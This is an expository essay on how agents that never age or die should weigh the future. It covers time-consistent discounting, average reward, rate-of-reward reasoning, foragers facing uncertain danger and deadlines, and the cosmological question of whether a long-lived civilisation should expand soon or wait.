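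With the growing reward and $H=2$, this reasoning produces two stable patterns. The agent collects either on every odd step at which the reward is still there or on every such even step. At step 1, it does better to wait if it will collect at step 2, and to collect at once if it won't. The first self can bring about the better pattern by waiting, and the agent then gets 2/3. The unlimited button had no stable pattern because each self cared about every later step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one stable pattern always exists when rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum. But there may be several, and the selves then need some way to settle on the same one.

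Finding a stable pattern can also take a lot of computation. Gan and colleagues show that when the discount factor varies over time, deciding whether some stable pattern begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, which means no algorithm can solve every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. When the factor is constant, an algorithm can find the best policy within such a bound.

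Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave simulated agents a similar choice in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*. At each step, an agent could take 4 units or continue along a route that yielded 1,000 units every six steps. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward collected 792 units, and one that stayed on the route collected 33,000. Exponential agents took the small reward when $\gamma$ was 0.4 or less and followed the route when it was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 their choices were inconsistent, probably because their planning method was only approximate. At one setting, a hyperbolic agent planned at all 200 steps to take 4 units now and start on the route next time, so it collected only 792. Theory predicts this pattern, but the setting at which it appeared is less trustworthy, because the simulated agents became more far-sighted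 as $\kappa$ rose, whereas in the formula a higher $\kappa$ means steeper discounting.

Small departures from consistency do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, judged by its initial preferences, is at most the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive steps, plus a small allowance for the distant future. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, as is cutting off an exponential discount function at a large enough depth. With $\gamma=0.99$, only about 0.004 per cent of the weight lies more than 1,000 steps ahead. They add that fixed-depth search seldom causes serious trouble in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games offer a reward that keeps growing in this way.

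A time-consistent agent can still wait forever. If pressing a button at step $t$ gives a reward of $t^2$, quadratic discounting with weights $1/(t(t+1))$ makes that reward worth $t/(t+1)$. This value always increases with $t$, so the agent never changes its plan and never presses the button. An agent with exponential discounting would eventually press it, because $\gamma^t$ shrinks faster than any fixed power of $t$ grows. With a horizon that lengthens with age, the designer does not have to choose a timescale, but there is less protection against endless postponement.

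### Averaging instead of discounting

A designer who dislikes all these weights can have the machine maximise its average reward per step over the long run. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, the quantity is

$$U = \lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_m}{m}.$$

Average reward distinguishes earning one unit per step from earning two, without preferring earlier steps to later ones. It also solves the problem of the machine that works to earn holidays. The machine can work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on. Working days become an ever smaller share of the total, so the average approaches 1, the highest possible. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes average reward as a natural measure for tasks that never end, though many basic questions about how much data a learner needs under it remain open.

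The average reward and the exponentially discounted value are closely related once the discounted value is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes a constant reward of 1 worth 1. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) explains that the best discounted value on this scale approaches the best average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1, at least in the environments that such work normally studies. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) gives an exact link for any fixed $\gamma$. It considers a world that returns to its starting state with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, where the average reward equals $1-\gamma$ times the discounted value in the original world. An endless machine with $\gamma=0.99$ therefore ranks its policies as if by average reward in a world that sent it back to the start every 100 steps on average.

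Hutter asked when the two measures agree for other discount functions and for any bounded sequence of rewards. He compared the long-run average with the discounted value of the remaining future, measured from later and later ages and scaled in the same way. If both settle down to a limit, the limits are equal. The theorem requires only that the weights have a finite sum and never increase from one step to the next. (The universal discount breaks the second condition, because a round-numbered step can outweigh the step before it.)

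But one measure may settle when the other does not. Suppose rewards of 1 and 0 come in runs that are each one step longer than the last: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on. The average settles at 1/2. The exponentially discounted value does not settle, because the runs eventually outgrow its fixed horizon. It is close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s. The horizon of quadratic discounting lengthens as the runs grow, and its value settles at 1/2.

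If each run is twice as long as the last, the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The discounted value still settles at 1/2 if the horizon grows roughly as the square of the agent's age, because the horizon then covers more and more runs. In general, a settled average guarantees a settled discounted value if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, and a settled discounted value guarantees a settled average if the horizon grows no faster than that. Power discounting meets both conditions, so one measure settles if and only if the other does.

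This agreement concerns the distant future and is little help in deciding what to do today. A machine that wastes its first million steps and then behaves perfectly has the same long-run average reward as one that behaves perfectly from the start, so average reward ranks them equally. The overtaking criterion ranks the wasteful machine lower because its running total never catches up.

Discounting also has a weakness in a machine that must keep learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) considers an agent that judges the risk in its whole stream of rewards from a fixed starting step. The factor $\gamma^n$ becomes so small that later rewards barely affect the judgement, which can leave the agent with little reason to keep adapting. Averaging the rewards does not shrink later ones in this way.

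### What an hour costs

An agent that maximises average reward over time has a reason to save time, even if it neither dies nor discounts. For example, a go player might intend to play for ever, starting a new game as soon as the last one ends. Each win adds 1 unit of reward and each loss subtracts 1. Slow games take an hour, and the player wins 70 per cent of them. Fast games take 20 minutes, and the player wins 60 per cent.

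A slow game earns $0.7-0.3=0.4$ units on average, and a fast one earns $0.6-0.4=0.2$. But three fast games fit into the hour that one slow game takes, so fast play earns 0.6 units an hour against 0.4 for slow play, and the player should hurry. Slow play has an opportunity cost even though the total is infinite either way and no opportunity is about to close. Unlike the cost in Ramsey's example, this one does not depend on a ceiling on enjoyment, because every hour of slow play leaves the player another 0.2 units behind.

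A learning program can use the same accounting. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes R-learning, an algorithm that judges each reward by how far it exceeds or falls short of the current average. When activities take different lengths of time, the comparison has to be with the average per hour. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, express the value of an activity that takes time $t$ and yields reward $r$ as

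$$v = r-\rho t,$$

where $\rho$ (rho) is the overall rate of reward the agent earns if it accepts such activities. For a single slow game among endless fast ones, $\rho$ is practically 0.6 an hour, so the game is worth $0.4-0.6$, or $-0.2$. The player should refuse it, and would even pay up to 0.2 units to avoid it.

In general, the activity itself affects $\rho$. If the agent earns $r_o$ in the time $t_o$ that it spends on other things between one such activity and the next, then $\rho=(r+r_o)/(t+t_o)$, and the value becomes

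$$v=\frac{r-(r_o/t_o)\,t}{1+t/t_o}.$$

When the agent earns nothing elsewhere, $r_o$ is 0 and the formula reduces to $r/(1+t/t_o)$, which is hyperbolic discounting with $\kappa=1/t_o$. A reward that takes ten hours to obtain is then worth half as much as an immediate one if opportunities are ten hours apart, and nine tenths as much if they are ninety hours apart. An observer could conclude that the agent had become more patient, although only its surroundings had changed.

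Sutlief and colleagues therefore argue that hyperbolic discounting, long taken as a sign of irrationality, is what we should expect from an agent that maximises its rate of reward. They do not claim that people and animals do this perfectly. Animals come close to the best possible rate when they accept or refuse a single offer, but when they choose between two offers, they take the smaller, sooner one too often. They attribute this error to giving too little weight to time spent outside the activity, which leads animals to overestimate how much reward they lose by waiting.

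Putting a price on time is not enough when the player can invest. Suppose a professional offers lessons at 50 units a week, and each week of lessons turns 1 per cent of the player's remaining losses into wins. The player can't play during lessons, and so also gives up the 100.8 units a week that fast games round the clock would earn. The first week of lessons therefore costs 150.8 units in all. It raises later earnings by about 4 units a week, so it repays its cost in under nine months. Every further week of lessons is also worth taking, because a gain that lasts for ever outweighs any finite cost, however small the gain, and so a player who reasons this way takes lessons for ever and never plays again.

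Under average reward, no number of weeks of lessons is best, because every extra week raises the long-run average a little, but endless lessons lose 50 units a week. Discounting does give a best number, but it depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ a week, the player should take 37 weeks of lessons and then return to the board for good. With $\gamma=0.999$, the player should take 207 weeks, or about four years, so the stopping date is as arbitrary as it was for the growing button.

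## A forager that does not age: danger and closing opportunities

For the wine owner and the go player, the best stopping date depended on a discount factor that someone had to choose. A forager's discount factor can come from its surroundings instead. The forager here does not age, and at first nothing can destroy it, although other animals can take its food. Later it can also die by accident.

### Crows, hawks and nets

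In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows, which do not care about ripeness, may arrive first and eat it all. Suppose that each day the crows come with probability $p$, if they have not come already. The fruit then survives $t$ days with probability $(1-p)^t$, so the crows have the same effect as a daily discount factor of $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.1, a crop of 100 berries that will ripen in ten days is worth $100\times0.9^{10}$, or about 35 berries now.

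The weight is the same if the daily danger is instead a hawk that might kill the blackbird or a gardener who might throw a net over the bush. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) accordingly uses "uncertain lifetime" to cover death, a broken promise and a reward that vanishes by itself. In Cavatorta and Groom's (2019) theory, doubt about whether a payoff will arrive adds to any pure time preference the person already has.

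The equivalence extends to whole plans, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). Suppose one agent lives in a world without danger and weights the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. A second agent doesn't discount, but has a chance $1-\gamma$ of dying at each step. It collects the reward at step $t$ only if it lives that long, which has probability $\gamma^t$. Every plan therefore has the same expected value for both agents, and they rank all plans alike. A designer who gives a program a constant chance of death gets the same choices as one who lowers its discount factor.

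The consequences of the loss can still differ, because a blackbird that loses its raspberries can look for food elsewhere and a dead one can't. Suppose the bird can have 40 berries now or wait ten days for the 100. If the danger is a hawk, waiting is worth 35 berries, so the bird should take the 40. If the danger is crows, and the bird could still find 20 berries after they came, waiting is worth about $35+0.65\times20$, or 48, so it should wait. The weight on the raspberries is the same in both cases, and the extra 13 berries come from the food the bird could still find after losing them.

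### A separate rate for each opportunity

An indestructible forager has no risk that applies to everything it wants, so it should discount each opportunity at its own rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of stored food, which another animal may raid, and a loan, on which the lender should charge interest in line with the borrower's chance of default.

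If the forager can die, its chance of surviving until it can collect a reward multiplies with the chance that the reward will still be there. The chances of avoiding personal death and human extinction multiply in the same way in Growiec and Prettner's model. The table uses made-up risks to show the delay at which a reward loses half its weight, both for an indestructible forager and for one with a 1 per cent chance of dying each day.

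| Opportunity | Daily chance of loss | Half-weight delay if the forager is indestructible | Half-weight delay if it may die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries on a bush | 10% | 6.6 days | 6.0 days |
| Buried nuts | 1% | 69 days | 34 days |
| A reliable debtor's promise | 0.1% | 693 days | 63 days |

Making the forager indestructible hardly changes how it treats the berries, because the crows will probably take them long before a hawk would have killed the bird. But it makes the forager eleven times as patient about the promise. The indestructible forager has no pure time preference, yet it would seem hasty to an observer who saw it only at the bush and very patient to one who saw it only as a lender.

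Separate rates can make the forager switch between opportunities. Suppose it can stay near either a bush that will yield 100 berries on day 10 or a store of nuts, worth 50 berries, that it can open the same day. At the start, the berries are worth 35 and the nuts 45, so it chooses the nuts. If both are still there on day 8, the berries are worth 81 and the nuts 49, so it prefers the berries. The switch is still time-consistent, because the forager has learned by day 8 that the crows have not come.

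### Not knowing how dangerous a place is

So far the forager has known how often the crows come. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou analyzed the case where the danger is constant but the animal doesn't know how large it is. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou assumed the animal values a delayed reward at its expected value, which excludes any dislike of waiting itself.

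The derivation treats time as continuous. A known hazard rate $\lambda$ (lambda) then gives a reward a chance $e^{-\lambda t}$ of surviving for a time $t$, and the corresponding discount factor is $\gamma=e^{-\lambda}$. (A hazard rate of 0.1 a day means a 9.5 per cent chance of loss over a whole day.) Suppose the forager thinks low rates likelier than high ones, and that its belief follows the exponential distribution with mean $k$, whose density is $\frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}$. To find the overall chance of survival, it averages over all the possible rates:

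$$s(t)=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{\frac{1}{k}+t}=\frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

This is the hyperbolic discount function. Each possible rate calls for exponential discounting, yet their average is not exponential.

| Delay in days | Weight if the hazard is known to be 0.1 | Weight if the hazard is unknown, with mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
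| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

Both foragers expect the same danger on average, and they treat tomorrow almost identically. They weigh the distant future differently because food can last 100 days only where crows are rare, and the uncertain forager thinks it may be in such a place. Its discount curve is an exact hyperbola because its belief about the rate follows an exponential distribution. If it instead thought every rate between 0 and 0.2 equally likely, the weight at ten days would be 0.43.

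Hyperbolic discounting usually leads to broken plans, but this forager keeps to its plans if it learns from experience. Suppose raspberries worth 4 units will ripen on day 10 and blackberries worth 6 on day 16. The bird can eat only one crop, and if crows come, they will strip both bushes. With $k=0.1$, the raspberries are worth $4/2$, or 2, at the start, and the blackberries are worth $6/2.6$, or about 2.3. The bird plans to wait for the blackberries.

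The crows have still not come by day 10, which is evidence that they come rarely. By Bayes's rule, the bird's belief after $s$ quiet days is still exponential, with mean $k/(1+ks)$, so its estimate has halved to 0.05. The blackberries are now six days away. Their weight is $1/(1+0.05\times6)$, or 0.77, which makes them worth 4.6. This is more than 4, so the bird keeps waiting as it planned.

A bird that resets to its first estimate still uses 0.1 on day 10, so it gives the blackberries a weight of $1/1.6$, or 0.625, and values them at 3.75. It takes the raspberries and abandons its plan, although it started with the same beliefs as the bird that learned.

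In general, after $s$ quiet days the learning bird gives a reward on day $t$ the weight

$$\frac{1+ks}{1+kt}.$$

This is the original weight multiplied by a number that is the same for every $t$, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. Halevy proves more generally that, whatever pattern the danger follows, an agent that updates by Bayes's rule keeps to its plans if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, which includes having none. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, likewise argues that time consistency depends on whether an agent measures time from the present or by fixed dates, not on the shape of the discount curve.

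The learning bird also grows more patient. At the start, it gives a reward ten days away half the weight of an immediate one. After 100 quiet days, it gives that weight to a reward 110 days away. An animal that ages may not grow more patient, because its body becomes frailer even as its estimate of the outside danger falls. In a version of Halevy's model that starts from the exponential belief, the estimated danger falls with age only if the agent's first estimate of its hazard rate is higher than the rate at which ageing makes that hazard grow. For an ageless forager the growth rate is zero, so the condition always holds. But the forager's growing confidence depends on its assumption that the danger is constant, so it would be misplaced after a quiet spring if crows always arrive in late summer.

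People often change their minds in the opposite direction, becoming less patient as a reward approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's learning agent does not do this. They offer another explanation, in which the forager is unsure when the fruit will ripen. Suppose that raspberries worth 4 are due on day 10 and blackberries worth 5 on day 16, that crows come at a known hazard rate of 0.1, and that each bush has a 5 per cent chance of ripening early on each day before its due date. At the start the blackberries are worth 2.2 and the raspberries 2.0, so the bird watches the blackberries. Each day without ripe fruit reduces the chance of an early meal, and the loss is greater for the larger meal. Soon after day 5, if neither bush has ripened, the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. It could have predicted this switch at the start and would not have wanted to prevent it.

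### A learner that allows for unknown danger

Fedus and his co-authors, most of them then at Google Brain, built Sozou's result into a reinforcement learner. Standard learning methods rely on a simple link between the value of one step and the value of the next, and this link holds only for exponential discounting. The researchers got round this by writing the hyperbola as an average of exponential weights:

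$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{kt}\,d\gamma=\frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

Their program learned the values of its actions under several discount factors at once and combined them in a weighted sum.

They tested it in Pathworld, a small artificial world in which the agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path $i$ has $i^2$ steps and a reward of $i$. In each trial, the agent faced a constant level of danger that it could not observe, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. An agent on path 5 survives its 25 steps with probability $1/(1+0.05\times25)$, or 0.44, so its expected reward is 2.2. Path 10 has a larger reward, but its expected reward is only 1.7 because the agent is less likely to survive its 100 steps.

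The researchers trained the program with hyperbolic discounting and no danger, then compared its estimates with the paths' undiscounted values when danger was present. Its mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.57 for the best single discount factor. This advantage depended on a roughly correct estimate of the danger. When the researchers set the estimated mean danger to half its true value, the program's error rose to 0.81, worse than the best single factor. When the danger came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic program had an error of 0.24, and a single factor of 0.975 did almost as well, with 0.27. The agent chose only once in Pathworld, so the experiment could not show whether it would keep to a plan.

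Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing program of the time, and improved its scores in 14 of 19 Atari video games. But a version that learned under several discount factors and acted on only one of them did nearly as well, so the gain came mainly from learning over several horizons rather than from hyperbolic choice. This is unsurprising, since the games contain little of the unknown danger that makes hyperbolic weights useful.

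### When the season ends and the forager does not

A season, a budget or a project often ends on a known date, unlike an opportunity that crows close without warning. Kosowsky (2024), in *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination*, models an agent that holds a resource and can spend it only when an opportunity turns up. Opportunities arrive at random, at an average rate $\lambda$, until a deadline $T$. Each has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent sees the quality before it decides, but never knows whether another opportunity will follow.

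Kosowsky's example is a funding agency that considers proposals as they come in and whose budget lapses at a deadline. In the simplest case, it has one grant to give. Let $V$ be the expected value of keeping the grant for a later proposal. The agency should fund the current proposal only if its quality is higher than $V$, so $V$ is the cut-off.

The chance that a new proposal beats the cut-off is $1-V$, and those that do beat it by $(1-V)/2$ on average. As time passes, the agency loses the chance of such gains, and so

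$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\frac{\lambda}{2}(1-V)^2.$$

An unspent grant is worth nothing at the deadline. With $V=0$ at time $T$, the solution is

$$V=1-\frac{2}{\lambda(T-t)+2}.$$

Here $\lambda(T-t)$ is the number of proposals the agency can still expect. If that number is $n$, the cut-off is $n/(n+2)$.

| Proposals still expected | Lowest quality worth funding | Chance of at least one more proposal |
|---|---|---|
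| 18 | 0.90 | Almost 1 |
| 8 | 0.80 | Almost 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agency turns down a proposal of quality 0.7 when eight more are to come, but accepts it when only two are. If it has a larger budget to divide, it spends more on a proposal of given quality as the deadline approaches. Kosowsky shows that the chance of another opportunity acts like a discount factor that falls to zero at the deadline. Far from the deadline, the agency prefers a larger budget next month to a smaller one today, but this preference reverses close to the deadline. The agency foresees this reversal, so its plans are time-consistent.

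The agency can still procrastinate if it overestimates how often proposals arrive. If it expects eight more when it should expect two, it holds out for a quality of 0.8 instead of accepting 0.5, and it is more likely to reach the deadline with the grant unspent.

The calculation applies even if the agency has a perpetual charter and gets a new budget the morning after time $T$. It also applies to an ageless bird that has to choose a nest site before the breeding season ends, or to a company that can use a machine only until a project finishes. The agent is under pressure to choose because it loses whatever it cannot carry past the date. If the agency could keep the grant for next year, when it would be worth 0.6, the cut-off would never fall below 0.6. With no deadline at all, the cut-off would be 1, and an agency that did not discount would reject every proposal that was less than perfect,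 the same trap as in the example of the ever-improving wine.

### Should an undying agent's goals include discounting?

A designer can write a discount factor into an undying agent's final goals, so that the agent cares less about benefits just because they come later. Or the designer can have the agent give every date equal weight and discount only instrumentally, in response to the dangers and deadlines it meets. The two designs lead to the same choices if the danger is constant and the agent cannot affect it.

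The best argument for having a forager work out its own discounting is that dangers change. A forager that moves from a place with a 5 per cent daily risk of death to one with a 1 per cent risk should care much more about the future. Its weight on a meal 50 days away rises from 0.08 to 0.61 if it works out its discounting from the current danger, but stays at 0.08 if its goals contain a fixed daily factor of 0.95 that stands in for the original danger. An agent that has this fixed factor and also allows for the real danger counts the risk twice.

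Fixed discounting also makes safety look less valuable. Suppose the forager eats one unit of food a day and can trade food for a reduction in its daily risk of death from 5 to 1 per cent. Without built-in discounting, its expected future meals rise from 20 units to 100, so it should give up as many as 80 for the reduction. With a built-in factor of 0.95 on top of the real danger, their value rises only from 10.3 to 16.8, so it would give up at most 6.5. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that danger may depend on what the agent does as well as on where it is, which a fixed factor cannot reflect.

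A great danger can weaken an agent's motive for reducing it, even if the agent has no built-in discounting. Growiec and Prettner find this effect with human extinction, because people who acknowledge the risk become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. Similarly, the forager gains 50 expected meals by reducing its daily risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but only about a quarter of a meal by reducing it from 20 per cent to 19 per cent. But the forager does not undervalue the reduction in the more dangerous place, since it has less to gain there.

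The best argument for building in discounting is that an indestructible agent in a safe place would otherwise work out that it has no reason to discount, and would then face the infinite totals that led economists to keep discounting. Danger doesn't always solve this problem. A forager with Sozou's exponential belief is certain to die eventually, yet its expected lifespan is infinite, because the weights $1/(1+kt)$ have an infinite sum. Fedus and his co-authors avoid the problem by considering only tasks in which the total stays finite.

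Opponents of built-in discounting reply that the agent can plan for a fixed number of years and then let that number grow, but this can fail, as in Hutter's example of a machine that works for ever to earn longer holidays. A better reply is that the agent can use average reward or the overtaking criterion, neither of which needs discounting. These sometimes leave the agent without a best plan, but so does discounting. The argument from infinity therefore shows that an undying agent needs some rule for endless futures, but not that the rule should favour earlier rewards over later ones.

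Another practical reason to build in discounting is that an agent may be unable to measure the dangers it faces. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that this is why animals have impatient urges. Animals can see how large a meal is and roughly when it will be ready, but not the full pattern of risk, so they evolved urges that suit the average case. These urges can mislead them in unusual surroundings. In experiments that Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green began in 1972, pigeons chose between a small meal soon and a larger one later, and could change their minds before the small meal arrived. Many of those that chose the larger meal then switched to the smaller one. The pigeons could also peck a key that removed the chance to switch. Few used this key often at first, but many of the birds that had kept switching eventually learned to use it.

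Dasgupta and Maskin find it puzzling that pigeons did not evolve a way to turn off the urge itself. They suggest that doing so may be physiologically too difficult, or that learning to commit may work well enough. A designed agent need not have the same limitation. If it cannot yet measure the dangers it faces, a built-in discount rate is a reasonable default, but the agent should be able to replace that rate once it has better estimates.

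## A civilisation in an expanding, cooling universe: hurry or wait

A civilisation that could last as long as the universe allows faces deadlines billions of years away. It has no fixed lifespan, but something could still destroy it, easily while it lives on one planet and much less easily once it has settled many galaxies. The universe's expansion is slowly carrying galaxies out of reach, which favours starting early, but the universe is also slowly cooling, which may make energy more useful later and so favours waiting.

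### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Space expands between groups of galaxies, but not within groups that gravity holds together. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion is speeding up because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy whose density never changes. Light that leaves Earth today will therefore never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the Hubble Deep Field and similar telescope pictures mostly show galaxies that are already beyond it.

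The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the horizon 16.5 billion light years away, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it. On average, three cross it every year. Gravity binds the Milky Way to only 54 other galaxies, and in about 150 billion years the Milky Way and those 54 will be the only galaxies that anybody starting from here could reach.

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
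|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Almost none |

Each year of waiting loses three galaxies, only about one part in 5 billion of the total, so Ord sees no cause to rush. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the speed of the spacecraft, by more than that proportion. By comparison, the forager at the raspberry bush lost a tenth of its expected crop with each day of waiting.

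### Bostrom's estimate of the cost of delay

Stars also burn while nobody uses their light. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what this costs in human lives. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain $10^{13}$ stars. He assumed that computers powered by one star could perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes $10^{17}$. The number of simulated people who could live at the same time is then

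$$\frac{10^{13}\times10^{42}}{10^{17}}=10^{38}.$$

If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means $10^{38}$ fewer lives, or about $10^{29}$ fewer for each second. For readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind, Bostrom also gave a figure that assumes ten billion biological people around each star. The loss is then still more than $10^{13}$ lives a second.

These totals assume that the missing lives would have been worth living, that their absence is a loss, and that each life counts in full however many other people there are. Bostrom allows only a little discounting for time.

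Bostrom also treats unused starlight as the main loss in his estimate. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can give off 5.7 per cent. If a civilisation could turn a reasonable fraction of the mass into usable energy, the starlight it missed would hardly matter, and most of the lives that Bostrom counts as lost would only be postponed.

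Bostrom argues that it would be worth waiting more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) by a single percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose at most about 1 per cent of what they offer. On Ord's figures, the case for waiting is even stronger, since the reachable volume takes 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never expanding, instead of the loss from expanding late.

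This argument favours delay only if the extra time makes the civilisation safer. If a civilisation on one planet has a one in a million chance of extinction each year, waiting 10,000 years lowers its chance of success by about one percentage point. That risk would be a reason to spread out soon even if galaxies were not receding.

Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which morality concerns people who exist or will exist, and it is no loss if merely possible people never exist. People alive now might share in the benefits of expansion if medicine could stop ageing in time, so even a civilisation that may last forever has a reason to hurry before its members die. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk that haste causes a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive.

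### Saving energy for a colder sky

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation should claim its territory early and then do almost nothing for over a trillion years. They call this aestivation, the summer counterpart of hibernation, and suggest it could explain why astronomers see no aliens.

Their argument starts from Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ turns at least

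$$E=kT\ln 2$$

of energy into heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means keeping enough of a record to retrace its steps. It still has to erase some bits to correct errors and reuse memory. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it sends the resulting heat into the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang. This glow is now at 2.7 kelvin, or 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Each time the universe doubles in size the temperature halves, and a joule of energy can erase twice as many bits.

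The cooling eventually stops, because the event horizon gives off its own radiation at a constant $2.67\times10^{-30}$ kelvin. Today's temperature is about $10^{30}$ times higher, so waiting increases the computation possible per unit of energy by that factor. The energy in the Earth's mass alone, if used then, would support more computation than all the energy in the observable universe would now.

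Temperature halves each time distances in the universe double, so a fall by a factor of $10^{30}$ takes about a hundred doublings. According to Ord, distances will double every 12 billion years in the long run, which implies a wait of about 1.2 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues estimate 1.4 trillion.

Because the cooling stops, the civilisation can find a sensible time to start spending without a discount factor. If there were no lowest temperature, it could postpone spending forever, like the owner of the ever-improving wine. Sandberg and his co-authors call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

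A civilisation probably could not achieve the full gain from waiting. Near the lowest temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster would need $10^{17}$ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic machine would run at $10^{-8}$ kelvin, because further cooling below that temperature no longer makes error correction easier. The background will get that cold in about 270 billion years, and a joule will then be able to erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can today.

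Waiting also requires a very low risk of destruction. A gain of $10^{30}$ over 1.4 trillion years equals growth of about one part in 20 billion a year. A constant risk of destruction of one in 20 billion a year would cancel that gain, as would pure time preference at the same rate. Sandberg and colleagues argue that impatience is not a problem for a civilisation that sleeps through the wait, because it does not experience it. Sleep does not protect the civilisation from destruction, so for that they rely on backup copies. A system that keeps adding copies, even slowly, can have a nonzero chance of surviving for ever.

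### Where the waste heat goes

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that the heat need not go into the background radiation. The present universe is full of matter that has not reached equilibrium and can absorb more entropy (disorder).

For example, a civilisation could run an ideal heat engine between a hot body and a cold one, and use the work to erase memory until the two temperatures are equal. The disorder from the memory goes into the colder body. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far from equilibrium the bodies were at the start, so waiting a trillion years for the sky to cool would not let it erase more.

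On this account, waiting pays only after the civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. It then has matter at a uniform temperature, $x$ times as warm as the sky. If the matter's heat capacity is $C$, the civilisation can erase at most

$$N=\frac{C\,(x-1-\ln x)}{k\ln 2}$$

bits. When the matter is ten times as warm as the sky, the bracket is 6.7. If the civilisation waits until the sky is a thousand times colder still, the bracket is about 9,990. A greedy civilisation that used the first difference at once, and then each small new one as it appeared, would get little more than the 6.7. Halving the size of the later steps doubles their number but quarters what each one yields.

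Even then, Bennett and colleagues think the civilisation could put off the wait by trapping some background radiation in a container and using it as another body to absorb disorder. It could do this for as long as there was more matter to take over.

Their reply removes the main reason to stay inactive now, but it does not show that most computation will happen early. In the example, waiting allows about 1,500 times as much computation with the last uniform matter, in addition to everything the civilisation computed before. The civilisation only has to avoid losing heat to the warm sky in the meantime. Real machines would probably leak some heat, so there is still a weaker reason to postpone work whose heat the civilisation cannot contain. But Bennett and his co-authors doubt that even the final wait would be worthwhile in a more realistic model of the universe.

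Their argument also implies that the civilisation should gain control of stars early, even before it has a use for them, because a star shining into empty space destroys order that the civilisation could otherwise have used at any time.

Garrett (2026) moves further from aestivation in *Slysh haloes*, accepting that operations need not use more energy now than later and adding that a civilisation can find cold places without waiting. A joule can erase thirty times as many bits at 10 kelvin as at 300, roughly room temperature. An object 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is would settle at about 12 kelvin.

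*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) gives a lower final temperature for the sky, $2.2\times10^{-30}$ kelvin, which would raise the maximum gain by about a fifth. It also calculates that a civilisation confined to one causally connected region can dispose of at most about $3\times10^{122}k$ of entropy, however long it waits. This is enough for roughly $4\times10^{122}$ erasures.

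### Rivals for the same galaxies

A civilisation that delays expansion may find that others have already taken the galaxies it could have reached. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and stop where they meet one another. Nobody has observed one. The researchers estimate how common they are from the number of unlikely steps in the evolution of life on Earth and the assumption that humanity appeared at a typical time for such civilisations to begin. Because we see no alien regions in the sky, they infer that expansion is fast.

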